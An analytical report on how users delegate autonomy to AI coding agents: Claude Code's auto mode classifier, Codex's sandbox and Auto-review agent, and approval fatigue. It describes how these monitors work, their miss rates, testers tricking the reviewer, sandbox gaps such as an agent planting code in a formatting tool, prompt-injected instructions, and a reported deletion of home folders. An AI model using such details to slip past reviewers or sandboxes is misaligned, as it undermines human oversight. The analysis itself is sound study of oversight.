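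People were less involved in complex work. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and still in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This measure is generous because it counts a person anywhere in the process. Anthropic's explanation for the difference is that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks. The first reason is a small-scale version of Gwern's argument about human delay.

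Claude also scored groups of similar actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and few groups scored high on both. Retrieving patients' medical records, for example, scored 4.4 for risk but only 3.2 for autonomy. The scale is rough. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but a surprisingly low 2.2 for risk. Anthropic can't tell whether those trades took place, and it suspects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests.

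### Could the agents have handled more?

Anthropic argues that its figures point to a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, something other than ability is limiting their autonomy, and one possible reason is that users prefer to limit it.

The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed, along with better models. This is reasonable, although a gradual switch from old models to new ones would also smooth out a jump. The smooth growth didn't last. In Jellyfish Research's data for spring 2026, the longest runs rose to more than 150 minutes during the early adoption of Claude Opus 4.7 and then settled at about 90.

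The other evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But new Claude models came out during those months, and a better agent needs less help, so interventions would have fallen even if staff had always given it as much autonomy as it could handle. The figures show that autonomy rose along with ability, but not that it had lagged behind.

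Anthropic also compared the length of its turns with an estimate from METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 should succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 4 hours 49 minutes, a measure it calls the "50% time horizon". The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable and says in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason across them. But in the main text it concludes that such evaluations and its own data together suggest users give models less latitude than the models can handle.

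The difference in units alone could explain the gap, because METR counts the time a person would need and Anthropic counts the time the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent working at seven times human speed, for example, would finish a task of 4 hours 49 minutes in 41 minutes, which is about as long as Claude Code's longest turns. METR's estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). At the same speed, that range would be 16 minutes to almost three hours of agent time.

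The median turn, by contrast, lasts 45 seconds. At seven times human speed, the agent does about five minutes of human work in that time, far less than any estimate of what the model could do. Either users give it less freedom than it could handle, or they mostly ask for small tasks.

There is good evidence that developers ask for small things. Among the requests that Baumann and colleagues could assign to a specific purpose, the most common was to understand existing code, at 18% of all prompts. Another 13% concerned version control, such as saving or merging changes, and only 12% asked for new code. Asking an agent what a function does is not a way of withholding autonomy from it. If developers kept asking such questions while occasionally giving the agent longer jobs, we would expect the median to stay stable.

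Users who give Claude Code less freedom may have good reasons. METR warns that an agent's time horizon doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task to it, because some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR's test tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents did worse on the messier ones.

Frequent checks can save work when an agent is unreliable. Suppose a task has five steps and the agent gets each one right 87% of the time, so it completes the whole task correctly about half the time. A developer who checks only at the end, and starts again after a failure, needs two full runs on average, or ten steps. If she checks every step and repeats only the failures, she needs fewer than six. At 99% per step, the two methods need 5.3 and 5.1 steps, so there is little reason to check between steps.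 This kind of caution fits the output reading better than the bounded one, because it should fade as agents become more reliable.

Real agents fell well short of that reliability. In the open-source sessions, only 59% of the code agents produced survived into the developers' commits. In sessions where agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 where people and agents both contributed. The median cost per 100 committed lines was also higher, at $2.71 compared with $0.92. The tasks may have differed, so the extra autonomy didn't necessarily cause the extra cost.

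Yet the share of nearly all-agent sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the months before September. This doesn't fit well with the view that users grant only as much autonomy as the results justify. Some users may not have known about the weaknesses or the cost per line, or may have cared more about saving time. The sample is also unusual, because it includes only early adopters of one logging tool who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project.

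### Who plans and who executes

Anthropic's follow-up study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counted as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. The study doesn't extend the earlier curves for turn length and auto-approve.

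This is close to Drexler's division between tactical and strategic decisions. It is also evidence that users shift their control to the plan as approvals decline, as the bounded reading would predict. It can't settle the disagreement with Gwern, who expects people to hand over the larger choices later, because a single average over seven months doesn't show whether the 70% is falling.

In the June results, each prompt from a user whom Claude rated an expert at the task set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Precise instructions were one of the signs of expertise that the classifier looked for, so longer runs may partly reflect clearer instructions rather than greater trust. An agent with a clear description of the fix can go further before it needs the developer again. Claude also took more actions when users gave up more control. It took about 16 per prompt when it made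 more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

These figures exclude non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Users may supervise agents far less when they run them this way.

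## Claude Code's move from user approval to automatic checks

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before each file change and shell command. In August 2026 Anthropic began to reverse this default, and most new interactive sessions now start in auto mode, which relies on an automated reviewer instead.

### From prompts to auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two alternatives for developers who tired of the approval prompts under the old default. They could run the agent in a built-in sandbox, which was safe, but they had to configure it for each new capability, and anything that needed network access broke the isolation. Or they could use bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts and checks. Bypass mode needs no upkeep but gives no protection, so Anthropic recommends it only inside containers and virtual machines, where the agent can't damage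 the developer's own computer. The command that starts it contains the words "dangerously skip permissions", and users must accept responsibility for the consequences the first time they run it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode, a middle option, on 24 March as a research preview for Team plans. Administrators had to approve it before their staff could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). All users could choose auto mode from 10 July. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on individual (Pro and Max) and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set another mode.

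Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider, still had to opt in at that point. Anthropic planned to change their default within a month but took a little longer. On 23 September, its documentation page *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as their starting mode. Five days later, Aleinikov (2026) reported in *Claude Code Modes Compared* that version 2.1.283 had made auto mode the starting mode on every plan and provider, and Anthropic's documentation gave the same rule in early December. The rule applies to that version and later ones, in interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. Administrators can set a different starting mode or remove auto mode altogether.

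The main modes differ in who approves what:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | Who checks the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project | The user |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file commands | The user |
| Plan | Reading and exploratory commands | The user, who must accept a plan before any edits |
| Auto | Nearly everything | The automated reviewer |
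| Bypass | Nearly everything | Nobody |

### What happens to an action in auto mode

Each action that the agent attempts goes through a fixed sequence:

1. Claude Code looks for a matching rule. Users and administrators can write rules that allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt, and in most cases a match settles the matter. Auto mode ignores "allow" rules so broad that the agent could run any code it liked.
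2. Without a matching rule, the agent may read files and edit those in its working folder, since such edits are easy to undo.
3. Almost everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions.
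4. The action runs if the classifier allows it. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the job, and the user sees a notification and can approve the action by hand.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. It resumes once the user approves the action in question. In a non-interactive run nobody can answer a prompt, so the action simply doesn't happen and the agent carries on.

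In the shipping example, the agent can read the payment code and correct the shipping function without a classifier check. The classifier reviews the test run, unless the developer has already allowed that command. The agent can open a pull request without asking for approval, but the default rules block it from deploying the fix to the live shop or merging a pull request that no person has approved. The developer can also type "don't push until I've looked", and the classifier will block pushes. Anthropic warns that such an instruction can get lost when Claude Code condenses a long session, and recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

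Auto mode therefore removes most approvals of individual actions but protects the review of results. This is some way from open-ended autonomy, but most of the limits depend on a model's judgement, so they are less firm than those of a sandbox. Aleinikov points out that only the sandbox, which the operating system enforces, is a boundary around the program itself. Users can combine auto mode with a sandbox.

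Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, a change users may not have wanted. A developer who only wants fewer prompts about shell commands also gets fewer questions about the task, so her choice of mode doesn't show which of the two she wanted.

### How users treated the prompts

Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its March account. It attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving. Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside observer, wrote in the spring in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* that many people had been clicking yes mostly without thinking.

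The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all commands if nearly all were harmless. The rate does show how much approval slows the work. At a 3% rejection rate, a user answers about 33 prompts for every action she stops. If each prompt holds up the work for two minutes, as in the earlier example, that is more than an hour of delay per rejection.

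Users' settings are better evidence, because people had to change them deliberately. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice amounts to the same thing. It's unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so the proportion who had in effect given the agent free use of the shell could be nearly half or about a quarter.

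Sixty-two percent of users had at some time either used bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. Someone who once stopped the prompts for a test command may count the same as someone who always works in bypass mode. A more specific figure is that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, but it counts sessions rather than people, so heavy users count for more.

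These figures leave little doubt that many users disliked approving each action. They are much weaker evidence that users wanted an agent without limits. A developer who runs bypass mode in a disposable container, as Anthropic recommends, removes the prompts but keeps a strict boundary. Anthropic's figures don't distinguish her from someone who runs it on a laptop full of company passwords. Most of these users also had no easy alternative, since in June auto mode was still in preview and the sandbox took work to maintain.

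The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode, which interrupts users less but still blocks some actions, because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks. Since mid-May, about 10% of its sessions have included at least one block, and Gusto has kept the limits. But this is only one company, which Anthropic chose for its announcement, and its decision may not match what its engineers would have chosen.

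### Plans and single steps

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. The developer with the shipping bug might ask for a smaller fix after seeing a plan to rewrite the whole checkout page.

The difference suggests that people want control over goals and methods more than over individual steps. It also fits Anthropic's June study, in which users made most planning decisions but few execution decisions. But the two rejection rates aren't directly comparable. The option for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change, so many of the 39% are probably requests for revision. People also tend to use plan mode when they want to discuss the work first, while approval prompts used to appear for everyone.

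A plan also contains many decisions, and a single bad one is enough for a user to reject it. If she objects to any given step 3% of the time, and the steps are independent, she has about a 39% chance of objecting to something in a 16-step plan (1 − 0.97¹⁶). This could in principle explain the whole difference in rejection rates between plans and prompts, even if she cares no more about a step in a plan than about a command in a prompt. She would still have good reason to prefer plans, since she would stop something once in every two or three plans rather than once in 33 prompts, and would do so before the agent had spent time on the work.

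Some developers have stopped reviewing plans as well. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) says he dropped plan mode in June and moved all his work to auto mode. Aleinikov reports that a September post titled "Plan mode is dead" drew nearly 500 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, but he still recommends plan mode for large restructurings and unfamiliar code. If most users followed Vonk, this would support Gwern's prediction that people eventually hand over the larger choices too. However, a few enthusiasts are weak evidence of that, and a developer who skips the plan may still read the pull request.

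### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence that automatic checks are safer than prompts is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It hired them through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session in a test environment, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

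The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89.0%. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. By these figures, if a tester had reviewed every command after auto mode did, the share stopped would have risen only to 89.6%, and 110 commands would still have got past both.

Testers also stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the best evidence for approval fatigue in Anthropic's data, although the testers who got that far may have differed from the others in how closely they read to begin with.

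The artificial setting probably made people look worse at catching dangerous commands than they are. The testers lost nothing if they approved a command that wiped a database, whereas a developer at the online shop could lose her customers' orders. She also knows her own project and might notice that a command has no business there. On the other hand, real developers have deadlines, and they may see hundreds of harmless prompts before a bad one. To match auto mode, they would have to stop more than six times the share of dangerous commands that the testers stopped. Some careful developers may manage that, but it would be surprising if most did.

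The experiment also used commands that were clearly dangerous, which should favor a classifier. In many real cases, the danger depends on what the user meant. "Clean up old branches" might refer to copies on the user's own computer or to ones that colleagues still use. In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real risky actions that Claude had attempted at the company, and the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Later improvements reduced the misses in a separate test with the safety company Apollo Research, but did not eliminate them.

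A reviewer that blocks everything would catch every dangerous command, so false alarms matter as well. Anthropic's published account of the experiment doesn't include the number of harmless commands that the testers or the classifier would have stopped. In the March test, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, which is somewhat reassuring.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, because agents that run longer without interruption use more tokens. The head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, is also enthusiastic about auto mode, saying in Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default* that he and his team use it exclusively and couldn't imagine going back to prompts. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a modest bias to explain, but the company's interest shows in its choice to compare auto mode's safety with that of an average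 user clicking through prompts. In March Anthropic conceded that for someone who carefully approves every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real manually approved sessions with real auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, with "serious" defined as at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode also did better at every lower level of severity that Anthropic tested.

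These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the flagging may have worked differently in the two modes, so auto mode could have a lower rate without causing less harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode had 100,000 sessions, that 63 in each involved serious harm, and that the safety systems flagged all of those. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer sessions contain more actions that look suspicious, the rate would be 2.4%.

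The users and their work may have differed too. In May and June, auto mode was opt-in and ran only on newer Claude models, while some manual sessions may have used older, more error-prone ones. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so manual sessions may have involved more systems where serious harm was possible. But users tend to give auto mode longer tasks, which probably made it look worse in the comparison because more can go wrong. On balance, the comparison makes it unlikely that auto mode was much more dangerous than ordinary manual use, but it can't establish that auto mode was more than twice as safe.

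### Do users of auto mode get more done?

Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it "ship about 25% more PRs", or pull requests. Users were not randomly assigned to auto mode, and Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement whether it compared them with colleagues or with their own earlier output. Developers who use agents heavily see the most approval prompts, so they are the most likely to switch to auto mode, and they would probably have opened more pull requests anyway. The number of pull requests can also rise without any increase in work, because a developer can split one large change into three small ones.

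The claim isn't absurd, though. If removing the prompts raised output by 25%, they must have taken up a fifth of the time, because 1 ÷ 1.25 is 0.8. That is less than the half they took in the invented shipping example. The rollout would allow a better test. Team customers got the new default about six weeks before Enterprise customers, so Anthropic could check whether Team users' output rose relative to Enterprise users' during those weeks.

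Even a real gain of 25% would fit the view that people want more output at least as well as the view that they want open-ended autonomy, because it would give them a reason to drop the approval prompts whatever they thought of autonomy. Two of the customers in Anthropic's announcement still have people review the finished work. At Adobe, an agent builds and checks pricing and promotional pages, and engineers review the finished pull requests. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and has people review their pull requests in the morning. Both are clear cases of bounded delegation, though Anthropic again chose the examples.

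### Why use after August is weak evidence

Until August 2026, developers using auto mode had usually chosen it. It then became Claude Code's default, so developers may now be using it without having chosen it. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, complains that the update may have loosened teams' safety without anyone signing off on it. That is true of teams that used to read their approval prompts. For users who had given the agent free use of the shell, the new default is stricter, because auto mode sets aside their broadest permission rules.

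Anthropic has also made auto mode easier to enter and cheaper to use. When users approve a plan, the first option is to accept it and continue in auto mode, and prompts for shell commands now include an option to switch the session to auto mode. Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier's tokens on individual and Team plans a week before it changed the default. Heavy use of auto mode could therefore reflect its menu position and price as much as any preference for automatic checks.

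Staying in auto mode is at least weak evidence that users prefer it, because leaving takes one keystroke. When Anthropic changed the default, it asked many of the users who had set a different mode whether they wanted to switch. The share who declined would be direct evidence of attachment to the old controls, as would the share of companies that disable auto mode. The best test of the open-ended reading would be the share of sessions outside containers that still start in bypass mode, now that users can avoid most prompts without giving up the checks.

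## OpenAI Codex and work inside a sandbox

OpenAI's Codex starts with a technical limit, whereas Claude Code's auto mode relies mainly on a model's judgement to stop harmful actions. Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but the operating system stops it from changing files elsewhere or using the network. If the bounded reading is right, buyers should want something close to this, so it matters whether they keep the agent within these limits when they have the option not to.

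### Two separate controls

*Sandbox*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, describes two controls that users can set independently. The sandbox limits what the agent can do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. A user can turn off every permission prompt and keep the sandbox, in which case the agent has to do what it can within those limits.

By default, Codex running on a developer's computer can read almost any file she can, but it can write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and its commands have no network access. The developer with the shipping bug would see no prompts while the agent read the payment code, corrected the shipping function and ran the tests, unless the tests needed a package from the internet. The same limits apply to every program the agent starts, so it can't escape them by writing a script.

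In November 2026, OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explained the reasons for these defaults. Compilers and other tools rely on files all over the computer, so letting the agent read only the project folder would break many ordinary jobs. This access means the agent may also be able to read passwords stored elsewhere, though it can't upload them directly without a network connection. Codex's settings folder is read-only so the agent can't loosen its own limits.

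The sandbox still has some gaps. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that plants malicious code in a formatting tool installed inside the project. The developer's editor might later run that tool outside the sandbox. The developer might not notice the change because version control often ignores the folder that holds such tools.

In the cloud, Codex works in containers that OpenAI runs, with no access to the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, during an initial setup phase the container can use the network to install software and can read any passwords or keys the user supplied. Codex removes these secrets before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline unless the user turned on internet access.

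### Default mode, Auto-review and Full Access

Codex's three main modes differ in whether the sandbox is on and in who decides about actions that need to go beyond it.

| Mode | Sandbox | Who decides about actions outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | On | The user |
| Auto-review | On | The automated reviewer |
| Full Access | Off | Nobody |

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which has a second agent review the coding agent's requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox itself doesn't change. The second agent receives a condensed record of the session and the proposed action, then approves or denies the action. Its policy is to deny actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords or causing damage that the user probably can't undo, but it can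 approve a risky action if the user has clearly asked for it.

When the reviewer denies an action, the main agent receives the reasons and an instruction to find a safer approach or ask the user, rather than look for a workaround. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can override a denial for one retry, but the reviewer reviews the action again and may still refuse.

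The automated reviewer has a smaller role in Codex than in Claude Code, where the classifier checks most shell commands. Codex runs commands without review if they stay inside the sandbox. It therefore relies less on a model's judgement, but its reviewer can't catch damage inside the project folder. The Codex reviewer also receives the output of the agent's tools, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier. This output gives the reviewer context for a request, but may also expose it to hostile instructions.

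### From 720 interruptions to three

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

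In default mode, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. Auto-review reduced that to three, a 240-fold drop that appears to be the basis for OpenAI's claim of "roughly 200x" fewer stops. The exact ratio doesn't mean much, because one more stop would have made it 180 and one fewer 360. Trębacz and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and warn that the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox's settings.

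An agent that needed approval for everything would have produced 10,000 prompts. The sandbox made 9,280 of them unnecessary before the reviewer got involved, without any AI judgement. If each prompt held up work for two minutes, as in the earlier example, the remaining 720 would add 24 hours of waiting, while three would add six minutes.

Codex may reach the limits of its sandbox more often at other companies. The internal setup that OpenAI (2026) described in May is looser than the product's default. The sandbox includes staff's usual development folders, Codex can reach some approved websites, and certain harmless commands can run outside the sandbox without approval. With the default settings, more of the 10,000 actions might have needed review.

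Fewer interruptions are an improvement only if the reviewer stops the right actions. In tests with mostly invented cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent would have leaked data, weakened security or done something irreversible. It also denied 99.3% of actions that would have run malicious code or sent data out because of hostile instructions planted in material the agent read. That figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues thought most of the additional misses weren't serious.

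So the reviewer may miss about one overeager action in ten. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not report how many of the same actions people would have stopped. Its testers also found ways to trick the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues advise against relying on it when a model deliberately hides its intentions.

### Did users object to the boundary or the interruptions?

OpenAI built Auto-review because of how people behaved in default mode. Some switched to Full Access. A "sizable minority" within OpenAI wrote a rule that allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run practically any program outside the sandbox. One person had pre-approved a command that starts a second Codex agent with no sandbox and no prompts. Others approved requests they didn't fully understand, partly because of the approval fatigue that Anthropic also found.

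These users may have wanted no boundary, or they may have been happy with the boundary but tired of answering prompts about it. The broad rules better support the second explanation. Anyone who wanted no limits could choose Full Access from a menu. Writing a rule for Python takes more effort and leaves the sandbox on for other commands, so users most likely did it because prompts about Python kept appearing. The person who pre-approved an unrestricted second agent is harder to explain this way.

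Full Access is more ambiguous. Users who only disliked prompts could have turned them off and kept the sandbox, so those who chose Full Access may have objected to the sandbox's limits. But they may also have chosen it for network access or convenience. An agent with no prompts and no network can't download a missing package. Allowing network access inside the sandbox requires a configuration change, while Full Access turns off prompts and allows network access in one step.

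Auto-review allows the same test in Codex as auto mode does in Claude Code. It approves about 99% of requests to go beyond the sandbox, so people who used Full Access only to get their work done have little reason to keep using it.

The test could also help separate the bounded reading from the output reading, because each Auto-review takes time and counts toward the customer's Codex usage. Someone who chooses Auto-review over Full Access gives up some speed and usage for the sake of control. But they give up so little that a user who cares only about output might make the same choice, to avoid losing a day's work to a bad command.

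### What OpenAI's staff and customers chose

By the end of April, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app, and its share was growing. The setup that OpenAI described in May turned Auto-review on and allowed only the two sandboxed modes, not Full Access, under rules that staff could not override. Auto-review's large share is consistent with people wanting fewer interruptions rather than no boundary, but it may also reflect those rules.

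OpenAI was testing different settings for different teams, and it didn't say when the ban began, so some staff may have had a freer choice in April. At most, their use of Auto-review shows that they preferred it to answering prompts themselves, not that they preferred it to having no boundary.

OpenAI's decision to keep Codex in a sandbox is more informative than its employees' behavior, because the company knows the agent better than any customer does. The decision shows that one employer clearly prefers to delegate work within limits, although OpenAI has unusually valuable secrets to protect and an interest in promoting its own safety features.

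OpenAI's staff also differ from ordinary customers in how they work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and outside economists of Codex usage, points out that staff have no usage limits, know the models well and get a lot of training. In one week in June 2026, 28.6% of them ran five or more agents at once at some point. About two-thirds of outside users never ran even two at once. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) gives a higher figure for concurrent use, with roughly half of all users running several tasks at once at some point in the day, but running five is clearly unusual. A person with five agents gets prompts from all of them, so an automated reviewer saves her much more time than it saves someone with one.

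There seems to be no public figure for how OpenAI's customers divide between the three modes, though a company can record the sandbox and approval settings of every session by turning on Codex's activity logs. At least some customers were still choosing Full Access in July 2026, three months after Auto-review came out. That month, Codex deleted some users' home folders while running with Full Access on and Auto-review off, according to *Будьте обрежені*, a report on the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua.

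Johnston and colleagues measured the size of the tasks customers hand over by having an AI model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The sample included only people who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The share also rises when people simply send more requests, because each one is another chance to exceed eight hours.

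The first request in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Johnston and colleagues infer that people start with the broadest part of a job and then ask for refinements. This would fit bounded delegation well, since the user hands over a large task, reviews the result and asks for corrections. It would fit less well with an agent pursuing a broad goal on its own.

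### Changes since August 2026

OpenAI does not seem to have followed Anthropic in making an automated reviewer the default. According to its documentation from May and June, approval requests go to the user unless someone changes the setting. On 7 August, Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) reported a new command-line option for turning on Auto-review, which suggests that it was still off by default. The sandbox defaults OpenAI described in November were also unchanged, with writing limited to the project and network access off.

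Other changes have reduced prompts inside the sandbox and made its boundary stricter. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, on 20 August OpenAI retired an approval policy called "untrusted", under which Codex asked before running any command that could change something, even inside the sandbox. Developers who want such prompts now have to write rules for particular commands. On Linux and Windows, the sandbox had also allowed access to some files when it couldn't determine whether the agent had permission. The next version blocks access in those cases.

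Vaughan writes a personal blog and takes some of these details from other blogs, so they are less certain than OpenAI's own statements. If he is right, OpenAI removed the strictest form of human approval while strengthening the sandbox, which largely fits the bounded reading. But the company made the change for everyone, and how many people still wanted the old prompts is unknown.

### Office work without tests or version history

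Software work is unusually easy to delegate because automated tests catch some mistakes and version control lets people undo others. Codex accordingly recommends letting the agent edit files in folders under version control but giving it read-only access elsewhere. The spread of Codex to office work is therefore a useful test of whether people still want to hand over whole tasks when errors are harder to find and reverse.

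Suppose the online shop's accountant asks Codex for a spreadsheet of refunds owed to customers who paid twice for shipping. If the agent counts some orders twice, no test will fail. The sandbox won't prevent the error, because the agent is supposed to write that file, and Auto-review won't check it either. The accountant has to check the figures herself or trust them.

Many office workers are at least trying Codex. In June 2026 they were about a fifth of its users, and their number was growing over three times as fast as the number of developers. In a given week, 72% of them used it to produce documents, spreadsheets, images and similar work. But 46% also used it to write code, so some of their use is still software development, and they can test some of what Codex produces.

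The growth rates are less impressive than they look. OpenAI reported that the number of non-developers using Codex through organizations had grown 189-fold since August 2025, but from a very small base. During the same period, OpenAI released desktop apps and opened Codex to people on its free plan, which made it much easier to try.

Outside OpenAI, office workers still rely on Codex much less than engineers do. Johnston and colleagues measured Codex's share of each person's combined ChatGPT and Codex output. It averaged 26.8% for engineers at customer organizations and 1.9% for legal staff. The lack of reliable checks could explain some of this gap, but lawyers may also have had less training or no access to the files they needed. At OpenAI, Codex's share in departments such as legal and recruiting rose from almost nothing in January to about 75% by early May, during a company-wide effort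 to get people to use it. People can evidently use Codex heavily for work without automated tests, at least with that much encouragement.

Checking an agent's work can take expertise. Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford, asked Claude Code to update a paper he had published on voting by mail, and it collected new data, ran the analysis and wrote a draft. He then hired a graduate student to audit the result by hand. Hall told Axios that the agent had missed some data, coded some incorrectly and needed close supervision by someone at PhD level. This is one case, and it involved Claude Code rather than Codex, but a lawyer or an accountant would face the same difficulty because an incomplete analysis can look finished.

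OpenAI counts approval and verification among the main burdens of office work, and gives the example of a law firm's partners reviewing a draft. Gwern's argument about human delay applies most strongly here. If a report takes five hours to write and one hour to review, even an agent that writes it instantly makes the whole process only six times as fast. Office workers will be tempted to skim the report if they want only output, but perhaps not if they are responsible for the result.

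OpenAI's products for office workers have kept permission requests. A sandbox around one folder is less useful when the work runs through email, calendars and shared documents, so these products also limit apps and tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* describes agents for teams, released in April 2026, that can ask for approval, and administrators limit which tools staff may use. When Codex operates programs on a Mac, it asks the user before opening each new one, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026). OpenAI's documentation from May says Auto-review does not take over these prompts.

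In July OpenAI added ChatGPT Work, a mode for people who don't code. Andrew Ambrosino, who leads the app, complained in Big Technology's *OpenAI's Plans For Its New ChatGPT Superapp* that many such products "nerf things that coding can just do", and said OpenAI was trying to avoid that. ChatGPT Work still asks for permission, but Mac users can mark an app as "Always allow". The share who do so for their email would be better evidence of how much freedom office workers want to give an agent than the growth in the number of office workers using one.

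## Cursor's move from autocomplete to cloud agents

Cursor began as a code editor with autocomplete, a feature it calls Tab, and later added an agent. Customers got both in one product, so they could move from one to the other without buying anything new. In *The third era of AI software development*, Truell (2026), the company's co-founder, reported that Cursor had about 2.5 Tab users for every agent user in March 2025. By February 2026 it had two agent users for every Tab user. (SpaceX, which now owns Cursor, renamed it Grok Build on 30 November 2026, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).)

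### Why the ratio reversed

The ratio could have reversed even if no one gave up autocomplete. If Cursor had started with 250 Tab users and 100 agent users, then gained 400 users who used only the agent, it would have had 500 agent users and still 250 Tab users. Tab use also falls automatically as agents improve, because Tab makes suggestions while someone types, and a developer whose agent writes the code types very little.

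Defaults probably explain some of the change. Cursor made the agent its default mode in February 2025, according to Sacra's *Cursor Shifts to Agentic IDE*. Tab users still far outnumbered agent users a month later, so the new default didn't convert most existing users at once, but everyone who joined afterwards started with the agent as the default. Cursor 3, a redesign of the product, centers on chat rather than the editor. Ou, who writes a personal blog, says this led him to compare Cursor with Claude and Copilot instead of with other editors. Any ratio of agent users to Tab users measured after the redesign would partly reflect the new interface.

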